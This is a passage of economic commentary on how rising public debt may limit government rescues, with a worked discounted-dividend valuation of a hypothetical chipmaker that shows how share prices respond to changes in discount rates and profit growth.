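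The Bank of England warns that rising public debt is reducing governments' ability to respond to future shocks. The Congressional Budget Office has a rule of thumb for ordinary conditions, by which a $2 trillion rescue, about 6 per cent of American output, would raise interest rates by only 0.12 percentage points. Conditions may not be ordinary when a rescue is needed. In France, fiscal and political uncertainty helped push up government bond yields this year, and hedge funds that had borrowed to buy the bonds made matters worse by selling. A rescue that frightened bond investors could raise the discount rate for the shares it was meant to help.

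### A worked example

A hypothetical chipmaker will earn $10 a share next year and pays all its profits to shareholders. Investors expect its profits to grow by 5 per cent a year until the tenth year and by 3 per cent a year after that. They require a return of 10 per cent, which is a safe rate of 5 per cent plus an equity risk premium of 5 per cent. Adding up the discounted payments gives a share price of $162, close to Nvidia's price in late November. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

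| Change in assumptions | Share price | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | $162 | – |
| Discount rate rises to 11% | $141 | −13% |
| No profit growth until the tenth year | $118 | −27% |
| Both of these | $104 | −36% |
| Profits from the second year onward are half as large | $86 | −47% |
| Profits are half as large and the discount rate rises to 11% | $75 | −54% |

A one-point change in the discount rate affects the price more than a one-point change in growth over the first decade. Lowering that growth from 5 to 4 per cent reduces the price by only 6 per cent. But profits are much less predictable than discount rates. Since the end of 2022, the ten-year Treasury yield has stayed within a range of about two percentage points. Nvidia's profit fell by 55 per cent in the year to January 2023, then rose almost sevenfold the following year. An investor in a company like Nvidia should spend more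 time on what customers will buy, and how they will pay for it, than on the Fed's next meeting.

By the same arithmetic, if profits halve and a Fed rescue permanently lowers the discount rate by one point, to 9 per cent, the share price recovers from $86 to $100, still 38 per cent below where it started. To restore the whole loss, the discount rate would have to fall permanently by about 3.3 points. With the same equity risk premium, that would mean a ten-year Treasury yield of less than 2 per cent.
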